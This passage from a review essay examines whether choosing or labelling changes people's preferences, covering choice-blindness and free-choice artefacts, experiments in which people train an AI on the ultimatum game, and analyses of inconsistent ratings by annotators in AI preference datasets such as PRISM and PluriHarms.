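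The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance. Someone who chooses one album over another has to accept its weak songs and give up the good songs on the other. She relieves the discomfort this causes by deciding that her album was clearly better.

In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that errors in the ratings could explain this result. Suppose a woman rates two albums 5 out of 10, but her true liking is 6 for one and 4 for the other. She picks the one she likes more. When she rates them again, she happens to get both right. The spread is (6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2, so choosing seems to have moved her preferences by two points. But her liking for each album hadn't changed, and her choice only revealed which one she had underrated.

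If she had chosen by coin toss, the spread would have been 2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging zero. If she had picked the better album 80% of the time, it would have averaged 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. So the false effect appears whenever ratings contain some error and choices partly follow true preferences, and both conditions nearly always hold.

Researchers often compared hard choices with easy ones, such as a choice between an item rated 8 and one rated 3, and found less spread after the easy ones. This comparison doesn't rule out the artefact, because the artefact is also small for easy choices. The first ratings already show which item a person prefers in an easy pair, so the choice adds little information.

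Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments, each with ten people whose true preferences never changed. Ratings of the chosen items still rose relative to those of the rejected ones. Most of this change came from lower ratings of the rejected item when both items in a pair were attractive, and from higher ratings of the chosen item when both were unattractive. This artefact has the same pattern that dissonance theorists predict from the discomfort of giving up something good or accepting something bad.

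The artefact should also last. The woman's true liking for the albums will still be 6 and 4 next week and next year, so the spread of 2 should appear whenever she rates them accurately. The artefact doesn't depend on memory either, so it could explain spreads found a week after the choice, or in patients with amnesia who couldn't remember choosing, which some researchers have taken as signs of a robust effect. A shift that fades, like the one Simon and colleagues found in their students' ratings of job features, is harder to explain as an artefact.

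### Removing the artefact

Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. Any spread between these two ratings must come from the artefact, because nobody in the group has chosen anything yet. The researcher subtracts this spread from the ordinary group's. With the two albums, both groups would show a spread of 2, so the difference would be zero.

Control groups of this kind have shown a clear spread, which confirms that the problem is real. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, choosing had no detectable effect beyond the artefact. When they made the choice more important to participants, the spread was somewhat larger than in the control group, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Izuma's own brain-imaging study also found a larger spread among people who had chosen before the second rating.

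Another solution is to make sure the choice can't reflect any preference. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters for two thousandths of a second. Afterwards people learned which destinations they had supposedly chosen, and they rated them higher than before. When a computer made the choice, their ratings did not change.

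Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from corrected designs and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, which did not correct for the artefact, had found 0.61. The corrected estimate is based on few results, and two of the four were significant only under a test that counts change only in the predicted direction. But in a later meta-analysis of corrected experiments, *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman also concluded that choosing has a real effect. So choosing probably changes preferences, but by considerably less than psychologists believed for 50 years.

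It is much less clear how long the real effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues retested people about three years after they had chosen between destinations, and later researchers often cite the study as proof that the change lasts. As a control, the same people made other choices at the end, after the second set of ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that the two sets of choices were therefore three years apart and may have differed in how closely they followed people's true preferences, which affects the size of the artefact. Sharot and colleagues also reported a significant difference from the control choices in the first session, but none after three years.

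### Liking a face after choosing it at random

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) used the blind method to find out which kinds of choice affect later preferences. In the first of four experiments, 20 people in Japan rated 240 computer-generated faces from 1 to 8. They were then asked which of two faces they preferred, but both were the same dummy face, shown for a hundredth of a second. After the participant pressed a key for left or right, two new faces appeared, with a coloured frame around the one on the chosen side. The participant had usually rated these two faces equally. When people rated all the faces again, their ratings of the framed faces had risen and their ratings of the others had not changed significantly.

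A second group of 20 picked the face they did *not* prefer, and their ratings of both faces stayed about the same. A third group of 21 picked the preferred face on some trials and the rounder face on others. As before, picking the preferred face raised its rating relative to the other face, but picking the rounder one did not. If anything, people then liked the face they had picked as rounder less than the other. Selecting a face, or seeing a frame around it, was evidently not enough to make people like it more.

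Whether annotation changes an annotator's preferences may therefore depend on the task. An annotator who picks the reply she prefers is in a similar position to the people in the first experiment. If she picks the reply with fewer factual errors, her task is closer to judging roundness and may not change her tastes. This is a guess based on 21 people looking at hairless faces, but it would be easy to test.

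In the last experiment, the experimenters explained the trick to 22 people before the second rating, aloud and in writing, so they knew their choices had been meaningless. Ratings of the framed faces still rose, which Nakamura and Kawabata take to mean that people can't easily undo the change once it has happened. But the difference between the framed faces and the others, which is the proper comparison, was not statistically significant (p < 0.1). Everyone also received the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether it weakened the effect. In all four experiments, people gave their second ratings soon after choosing, so none shows a lasting change.

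### From one choice to a general taste

A slightly higher rating for one face or reply would hardly matter to a developer, because an annotator rarely sees the same reply twice. It would matter more if choosing a warm reply made her prefer warm replies in general. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, argue that choosing an option can change a person's preference for its features in this way. In their model, a person has an ideal point, meaning the combination of features they like most, and tends to pick whichever option is closer to it. After each choice, the ideal point moves so that the person is more likely to make the same choice next time.

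Suppose that replies vary only in warmth, from 0 to 1, and that an annotator's ideal is 0.5. She compares a warm reply at 0.8 with a blunt one at 0.2. They are equally far from her ideal, so she is equally likely to choose either. By chance she picks the warm one, and her ideal moves to 0.55. The warm reply is now 0.25 away and the blunt one 0.35. If the model gives each reply a score of −5 times its distance, the scores are −1.25 and −1.75, and the chance that she picks the warm reply next time is

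1 / (1 + exp(−(−1.25 + 1.75))) = 0.62

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the labels change the scores. In Hornsby and Love's simulation, a chooser with no initial leaning made 10,000 choices between two types of option. Its first few choices happened to favour one type, and it ended with a strong preference for that type. Two annotators who started out identical could likewise end up with opposite tastes that are each internally consistent. The simulation only works out what would follow if people updated their preferences this way, so studies of people are needed to show whether they do.

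In their first experiment with people, about 1,000 online participants designed the front of a toy robot. Each participant then saw a second robot with all the features they had rejected. Both robots turned round to reveal patterns on their backs, which the computer had assigned at random. Participants liked the pattern unique to their own robot best, but only very slightly more than a pattern that both robots shared. They liked the pattern unique to the other robot least. However, the other robot also frowned, and participants learned that it disliked their design. They then had to reassure their own robot. They may have disliked the other robot's pattern because that robot was rude.

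In the second experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two fictional politicians on trivial grounds, such as whether he liked cats or dogs. The politicians then revealed opposing views on abortion, immigration or trade, which the computer had assigned at random, and participants marked their own view on a scale from 1 (left-wing) to 100 (right-wing). The median was 56 among people whose candidate held the right-wing view and 39 among those whose candidate held the left-wing view. The two groups' opinions still overlapped a great deal. A random person from the first group would be further right than a random person from the second about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the vote had made no difference.

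Most of the effect came from people who identified as Republicans, whose medians were 82 and 49.5. Among Democrats, the medians were 40 and 31.5, and the difference was not significant.

Random assignment rules out the free-choice artefact, since people couldn't have chosen a candidate for a view he hadn't yet revealed. But people were asked immediately after the vote how much they agreed with "your candidate's newly revealed opinion", and some may have felt that they ought to support their candidate. Also, nobody was assigned a candidate without voting for him. People adopt positions from politicians they merely support, as the survey about Obama and the imaginary Public Affairs Act showed, so the effect may depend more on having an ally than on making a choice.

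### After an unnoticed swap

Swap experiments are another way to avoid the artefact, because the experimenter decides which choices to reverse. If people come to like the option they wrongly believe they chose, their original preferences can't be the reason. Taya and colleagues tested this on 32 people in Singapore, who chose the more attractive face from each of 20 pairs. Participants explained their real choice in writing for five pairs. For another five, the faces were swapped, and participants explained a choice they hadn't made. They gave no explanations for the other ten. They didn't object to most of the swaps.

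Participants rated every face on its own about six minutes later, and 25 of them rated the faces again online after an average of 16 days. The table shows how much higher they rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

| What happened after the choice | Six minutes later | 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
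| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Six minutes after the choices, the swap had cut the preference for the chosen face by nearly half, but on average people still preferred the face they had originally picked. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of swapped pairs and 14.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 16 days the three figures were almost identical. With only 25 people, a small lasting effect could have gone unnoticed, but the large early one had clearly disappeared.

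Explaining a real choice of face strengthened people's preference for that face, at least for a few minutes. Taya and colleagues found no sign that the extra time spent looking at the face explained the change. Perhaps people looked for good points in the face they had to write about, and found some. An annotator who has to justify her labels in writing might do the same with a response.

Petter Johansson and colleagues had reported a stronger effect in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), but Taya and colleagues noticed a possible flaw. People rated both faces right after each choice, and the supposedly chosen one always came first. Someone rushing through the task could have given the first face the higher score every time. A later set of ratings, in random order, showed the same pattern, but people may have been repeating their earlier scores. Taya and colleagues avoided these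 problems by collecting all the ratings in a separate task with the faces in random order.

Changes in political opinions seem to last longer. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly reversed some of participants' answers about political issues and found that their views were still changed a week later. The shift was larger among people who had argued for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it. Someone who has argued for a tax can remember the argument, which may be why the change lasted longer than the change in preferences for faces. However, participants had also rated the issues again during the first session, so some of them may have been repeating those ratings a week later.

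Together, these studies are the best evidence that approving something can change a person's preference beyond the end of the task. But annotators don't normally receive a false record of their choices, so ordinary labelling could have weaker effects.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

Annotators also know that they are training an AI, which nobody in the experiments with faces or albums was doing. That knowledge can change what people do, according to experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers below about 30% of the total.

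In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half supposedly came from an AI and half from other participants, and the offers ranged from $1 to $6. In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. Another 103 people heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) but no more of the fair ones. Judging from the reported test result, the groups differed by about 0.36 standard deviations.

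The trainers might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later, so the second experiment added 107 people whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as 127 people who expected to meet their own AI, and both groups did so more often than 101 people in a control group. The differences from the control group were larger than in the first experiment, at about 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference in either experiment.

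Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little, though. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly selected round. If each offer came up equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up $1 on average before the 5% rule, or five cents in actual pay. The base pay for the six-minute task was about 85 cents. People might be less willing to train an AI to be fair if each rejection cost them an hour's wages.

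It is also unclear what changed their behaviour. Unlike the control group, people in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam during every round, with a reminder that their responses were training an AI. Some of them may have behaved better because they felt watched. Treiman and colleagues mention another possibility, that people who trained an AI for others hoped others would do the same for them.

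### When the training stops

A person can reject an unfair offer to teach the AI a lesson without having come to care any more about fairness herself. A simple model shows how alike the two can look. Suppose that an offer of x dollars out of 10 is worth x to her, minus a penalty for getting less than the other player:

value of accepting = x − a × (10 − 2x)

Here a is how much she minds the inequality. With a = 0.5, an offer of $2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and she rejects it, while an offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and she accepts. Suppose teaching the AI to be fair is worth 1.5 to her. She will then reject the $3 offer, because accepting it is worth only 1. She would also reject it if she didn't want to teach but her dislike of inequality had risen to a = 1, since the offer would be worth 3 − 4 = −1. In both cases she accepts $4. Her responses during training are therefore the same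 under both explanations and should differ only after training ends, when she should accept $3 again if she was teaching but keep rejecting it if her preference has changed.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran this test in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Across five experiments, people again rejected unfair offers more often when they believed they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited participants to play again, telling them their responses would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI still rejected unfair offers more often. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article published by the researchers' university, WashU.

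A wish to teach the AI can't easily explain this alone, unless people didn't believe that the training had stopped. Treiman and colleagues think that people had formed a habit. A person who has spent a session rejecting $3 offers may reject the next one because she is used to rejecting them. The result therefore doesn't show that people had come to care more about fairness.

Researchers can't tell a habit from a new preference by having people play the same game again. A better test would put people in a situation where a habit of pressing "reject" is no use, for instance by letting them divide money themselves or pay to correct an unfair split between two strangers. Those who had come to care more about equality should act on it there too.

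Later experiments by the same group offer clues about motive. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI that would respond to proposals instead of making them. Some participants expected to make proposals to this AI in a later session. They could earn more by accepting every offer, however low, because they would collect the money now and face an undemanding AI later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers infer that people relied more on intuition than on calculation, which makes it less likely that self-interest explains the earlier results. It also raises the possibility that many participants never planned to teach the AI anything, and that thinking about training simply brought fairness to mind. In that case, their rejections would be a constructed preference of the kind Zaller and Feldman describe.

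Attention also seems to matter. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, some people could choose whether to let their responses train an AI and whether to read about how this would work. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read about it. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. The readers had chosen to read, so they may have been stricter about fairness from the start. In the second experiment, people given short or long descriptions spent similar amounts of time reading and showed similar changes in behaviour. Annotators have to read instructions before they begin, so they are probably more like the readers.

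If so, a preference label may record what an annotator wants an AI to do rather than what she would enjoy reading. An annotator who loves sarcasm might mark down a sarcastic reply because she doesn't think a machine should talk to strangers that way, even though her own taste in jokes hasn't changed.

### The missing test on annotators

None of these experiments measured annotators' own tastes before and after a long period of labelling. The closest evidence comes from people who made a few dozen choices about faces, holidays or small sums of money.

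*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* studies how people pick up views about fairness from others, using a design that researchers could adapt. Participants first respond to ultimatum offers on their own behalf, then learn about another person's preferences, and finally respond on their own behalf again. Each offer in the first and last stages seems to come from a different, randomly chosen stranger, so participants have little reason to reject one to influence the proposer's future offers. Comparing these two stages shows whether participants' own choices changed, regardless of what they did in the middle stage.

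For annotators, the middle stage would be several weeks of work. Beforehand, everyone would choose between replies to their own questions, with no mention of training an AI. Researchers would then randomly assign them to label replies for warmth and tone, check replies for factual errors, or do unrelated office work. Weeks after the job ended, everyone would again choose between replies to their own questions, on a different website and with different wording. If the labellers had moved further towards warm replies than the office workers, labelling would have changed their taste. The fact-checkers' choices would show whether reading hundreds of AI replies is enough to cause that change.

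The study would need about 232 people in each of two groups (2 × 7.84 / 0.26²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between them. Measuring people's tastes beforehand would reduce that number, because researchers could compare each person's tastes before and after.

Several weeks of labelling could also have a much bigger effect than a single choice, depending on how fast each change fades. Suppose each day's work shifts an annotator's taste by one unit. If 90% of the accumulated shift remains the next day, the total will level off at 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 units, and nearly 5 will remain a week after she stops. If only half remains each day, the total will level off at 2 units and almost nothing will be left after a week. Researchers would therefore need to test people several times after the work ended. If they tested only on the last afternoon, when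 the shift is largest, they could easily mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

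## Repeated judgments and prediction tests in AI preference data

The most direct way to test whether an annotator has a settled preference is to show her the same comparison again after she has forgotten her first answer. Few preference datasets include such repeats. Developers have more often reported agreement between annotators, which does not directly measure whether each annotator's own judgments are stable.

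### Agreeing with others and agreeing with oneself

In 2022, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That year Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled its helpfulness and harmlessness data only about 63% of the time. Neither figure measures how often a person would give the same answer if asked again.

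Suppose that for every pair of responses, 84% of annotators have a settled preference for one and 16% for the other. Two annotators picked at random will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but each will always repeat her own answer. Now suppose instead that everyone mildly prefers the same response and picks it 84% of the time. Two annotators will still agree 73% of the time, but each will repeat her own answer only 73% of the time.

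The two kinds of agreement are related. If p is a person's probability of choosing response A, and all answers are independent, then for any pair of responses

average agreement with oneself = agreement between people + 2 × (variance of p across people)

A variance can't be negative, so on average people should repeat their own choices at least as often as they agree with others. In the first example the variance is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.134, and doubling it gives the missing 27%. High agreement between annotators therefore suggests that they would also repeat their own choices, provided their preferences don't drift in the meantime. It doesn't show that they have preferences, because a group of people like Carla, who all took whichever reply came first, would agree perfectly as long as the order stayed fixed.

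### Similar prompts, different responses

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants typed an opening message, saw up to four replies from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies at each later turn for the participant to rate. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

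Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts by turning each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they say is more than about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

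The PRISM figure is flawed because it comes from pairs matched on their prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the participant rated two different responses, so the different scores aren't a contradiction.

The same problem probably explains a much higher figure in the paper's appendix, where the median PRISM annotator is inconsistent on 56% of pairs. That figure is hard to get from the 683 pairs, because in an earlier draft only about 27% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistencies, which would make the median annotator's rate zero. But a median of 56% would fit well with a far larger pool that the appendix also uses, in which 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) differ by at least 15 points.

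The larger pool seems to be mostly different replies to the same message. Four replies to one opening message make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could produce at most about 48,000 pairs with identical prompts. Some messages got fewer than four replies, so one would expect a total near 44,000. If this is right, the 55% mainly measures how often people rated one reply at least 15 points above another, which is what Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do.

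### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted the pairs into four categories and proposed a way to handle each.

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example | Proposed handling |
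|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
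| Genuine but not yet settled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

In the most striking case, one person typed "Hello", got the same reply from the same model three times, and gave it ratings that spanned nearly the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no plausible preference could produce those scores. They interpret the case about Kanye West differently, because a person could reasonably see the reply as balanced one time and evasive the next.

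The 57% covers only 44 cases, all selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't estimate how many PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate a rate for the whole dataset. That would also require counting the identical responses that people scored consistently. Even then, the estimate could miss some non-attitudes, because a person with no view can give the same score twice by chance or habit.

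The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They coded each case on five features: the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They reported no check of whether a second person would have sorted the PRISM cases the same way. They classified all 18 inconsistent cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that the taxonomy captures a real distinction. But they had classified cases as non-attitudes partly because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about a greeting, so the pattern largely follows from the coding rules.

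### How far apart were the repeats?

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 cases as ratings given on different occasions, but they don't report how much time passed between the ratings. The gap was probably short, since the whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average. In some cases there may have been no gap. From the second turn of a conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model side by side, and the replies could be identical when the message was simple.

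One participant wrote, "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." The model replied that it was glad to have given some useful tips on investing, and the participant scored this reply both 100 and 50. It is much more likely that she saw two copies of the reply at once than that she scored it on separate occasions. Separate occasions would have required her to send the same sentence in two conversations about investing and get exactly the same answer.

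If so, the scores may not reflect a change of view. She may have given one of two identical texts full marks and left the slider for the other near the middle. Four of the 19 scores in the nine PRISM cases that the paper describes are exactly 50, which is a lot on a 100-point scale where participants couldn't see the numbers. Sliders that started in the middle would explain this, though nine hand-picked cases can't confirm it. The scores would then be measurement artefacts, even in some of the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes.

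This can't fully explain the greeting. Three scores for one model must come from at least two turns, because a model never gave more than two replies per turn. But the conversation before each greeting might have differed, and "How can I help you today?" is a poor reply in the middle of a discussion, though a fine one to an opening "Hello."

### Two ways of asking for the same thing

PluriHarms gives better evidence of instability if the 36% figure is set aside. The 673 comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs one prompt really was more harmful than the other. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked about teenagers of 14 to 16, so a person who rates them differently is responding to a real difference in harm.

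In a second analysis they counted a rating as inconsistent only if it differed by more than 30 points between two equivalent prompts, or if the less harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher. This reduced the total from 240 to 78, or 11.6%. Of the 78, 47 came from the three pairs they considered equivalent:

| What both prompts ask about | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
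|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor despite its safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, although both were requests for how to raise a reactor's power by tampering with its boron controls. One prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that people were constructing a judgment from the surface wording.

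A single researcher judged the pairs equivalent, and that judgment is debatable. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of any one prompt. Pairs this similar are probably two versions of one prompt, which the model would have written to differ in harmfulness. In the reactor pair, the average scores differ by 15 points, so people as a group did see a difference.

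The pair about apps is more convincing because its averages are almost the same. About 20 of the 90 people who rated both prompts moved by more than 30 points, but in both directions, so the shifts largely cancelled out. But one prompt specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps, so people with settled views could still rate them differently. Someone who cares most about intent might rate the second as worse, while someone reassured by its mention of studying the subject might rate it as better.

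Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings, because the dataset excludes anyone who failed attention checks and the remaining people easily told clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. Attention checks can't catch every lapse in a run of 150 ratings, but the Goldman Sachs pair supports their argument. A careless click on that pair would usually land far from 6 and produce a large difference, and only 5% of people showed one. Lapses at that rate couldn't account for most of the 22% and 24% of people who showed large differences on the other two pairs.

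Their second reply, about PRISM, is that inattention wouldn't produce non-attitudes on greetings but constructed preferences on questions of value. This reply is much weaker than the first, because they assigned those categories partly by looking at the content.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which two of 15 people shifted by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings, but it was too small to add much evidence.

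### Do stricter annotators have firmer views?

In PluriHarms, more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the less consistent annotators would therefore make the combined labels stricter. However, this measure of consistency isn't based on repeated or reworded questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

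inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's scores

A ratio well below 1 means a person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The paper treats this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

Suppose two annotators score five prompts about crime, ranging from a harmless question to a request for help with a murder. The first thinks the subject itself is dangerous and scores all five at 90, while scoring other subjects much lower, which gives a ratio of zero. The second judges each request on its merits and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a ratio near 1 if her scores on other subjects are similarly spread out. Each annotator might give the same five scores again next month, yet the first counts as consistent and the second as inconsistent.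 The first also has the higher average, 90 against 50.

So the link between consistency and strictness could arise even if everyone had settled views. Li and colleagues chose prompts to cover the range from harmless to harmful, so people who noticed the differences would have been especially likely to get a high ratio. The ratio had a strong correlation of −0.65 with the average harm score, but this may reflect two styles of judging more than who has real preferences.

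Ghafouri and colleagues next simulated a developer having only five annotators per prompt. They repeatedly drew groups of five from all annotators, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half, and compared the results. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

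The detailed results don't quite support that figure. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the label for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The headline number may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%, but a developer who filters out the inconsistent annotators would make only the first set of changes.

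Some labels would also flip if the developer dropped half the annotators at random. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. If 52 of 100 people consider a prompt harmful, a random 50 of those 100 would have a non-harmful majority about 27% of the time. Without a comparison to random dropping, we can't tell how many of the 17 flips are related to consistency.

There is also no evidence that the new labels are better. PluriHarms has no correct answers to check them against, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. So far, the analysis shows that filtering by this ratio makes the average stricter. A developer who wanted a stricter model could more openly lower the score at which a prompt counts as harmful.

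Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors caused by wording or layout push many labels the same way. A defender of current practice might call label errors harmless noise, but the standard approach assumes that errors are random and cancel out when developers combine labels. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to another defence, that better statistical models could deal with the errors. Such models would have to represent influences like wording and layout explicitly, however, and researchers need experiments on human judgment to know which influences to include. This argument is good, and it doesn't depend on the disputed figures.

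They also suggest that developers include repeats in new datasets. An annotator would see 5% to 8% of her items again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That would remove much of the uncertainty about datasets as a whole, but it would measure individuals only roughly. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20, chance typically moves a person's repeat rate by about ten percentage points. Ana, who slightly prefers warm replies, has a true repeat rate of 62.5%, so she could easily score 50% and appear to have no preference.

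### Preferences that last

Other research on the PRISM participants suggests that their preferences were more stable. Before their conversations in 2023, participants wrote down how they thought an AI model should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that about two years later, researchers showed 530 of them their own descriptions, asked how far they agreed that the old answer still represented their preferences, and let them revise it. The average revision was about 57 characters, roughly a short sentence. The standard deviation was 105, so most people probably changed little or nothing while a few rewrote a lot.

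This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the participants were approving a ready-made text. People readily approve statements they never made, and leaving a paragraph alone takes less effort than changing it. In a stronger test, participants would have written a new description before seeing the old one.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether people's stated priorities match the scores they give AI replies. Their data came from 1,396 PRISM participants, who rated the importance of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety, and then scored 29,347 replies to their opening messages. Almost everyone said helpfulness and factual accuracy mattered, with average ratings near 90 out of 100, so the researchers looked at which qualities each person ranked above the others. They then compared replies to the same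 message, so differences between people or topics can't explain the results.

Whether people's stated priorities predicted their scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. The priorities did not predict scores when the researchers used features of the text designed to approximate each quality, but they helped when the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model. For example, people who put creativity first tended to favour models that others had found creative, but not replies that scored higher on a textual measure of creativity. A researcher with only the textual measures might have concluded that the stated priorities were meaningless.

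Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusals, were at least as closely related to the scores as the textual measures of the seven qualities. Length is the clearest case. Participants who asked in their feedback for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more weight. Their rankings of the seven qualities didn't predict these differences. People's specific requests about the text in front of them seem to be more useful than their stated general priorities.

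Chen and colleagues also found that participants differed from each other in stable ways, especially in how much they cared about length. But information about an individual hardly helped predict which replies that person would prefer. At best, it improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved it by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues report that PRISM-X also found only marginal gains from training a model on one individual's preferences.

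A small gain doesn't mean that people have no preferences of their own, because the typical participant had only six conversations. Suppose that the weight people give to length varies between them with a standard deviation of 1, and that a single conversation measures a person's weight with an error of 3. After n conversations, the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between people is

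n / (n + 9)

This is 40% after six conversations and 87% after 60. With these numbers, a stable preference would be real but hard to measure from only six conversations. The participants also held all their conversations during one fairly brief task, so the stability Chen and colleagues found may not last for months.

### Past choices as predictors of new ones

If people have stable preferences that they can't describe well, their past choices should predict new ones better than their descriptions do. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* Their 267 American participants chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while writing, and they had a reason to write good instructions because the AI model's decisions could determine their bonus. Afterwards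 they made 13 new choices themselves.

Ellis and Huang gave the first 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another, and asked each to predict the new choices. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 more correct predictions out of 13. Two past choices were enough to predict the new ones as well as the instructions did. About half the participants were more predictable from their choices, a quarter were more predictable from their instructions, and a quarter were equally predictable from either.

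The participants seem to have struggled to write good instructions. When Ellis and Huang had an AI model write them instead, predictions from the instructions were about as good as predictions from the choices, so words can convey the information needed. Participants also had little idea which method suited them. When asked to pick the copy that would choose for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

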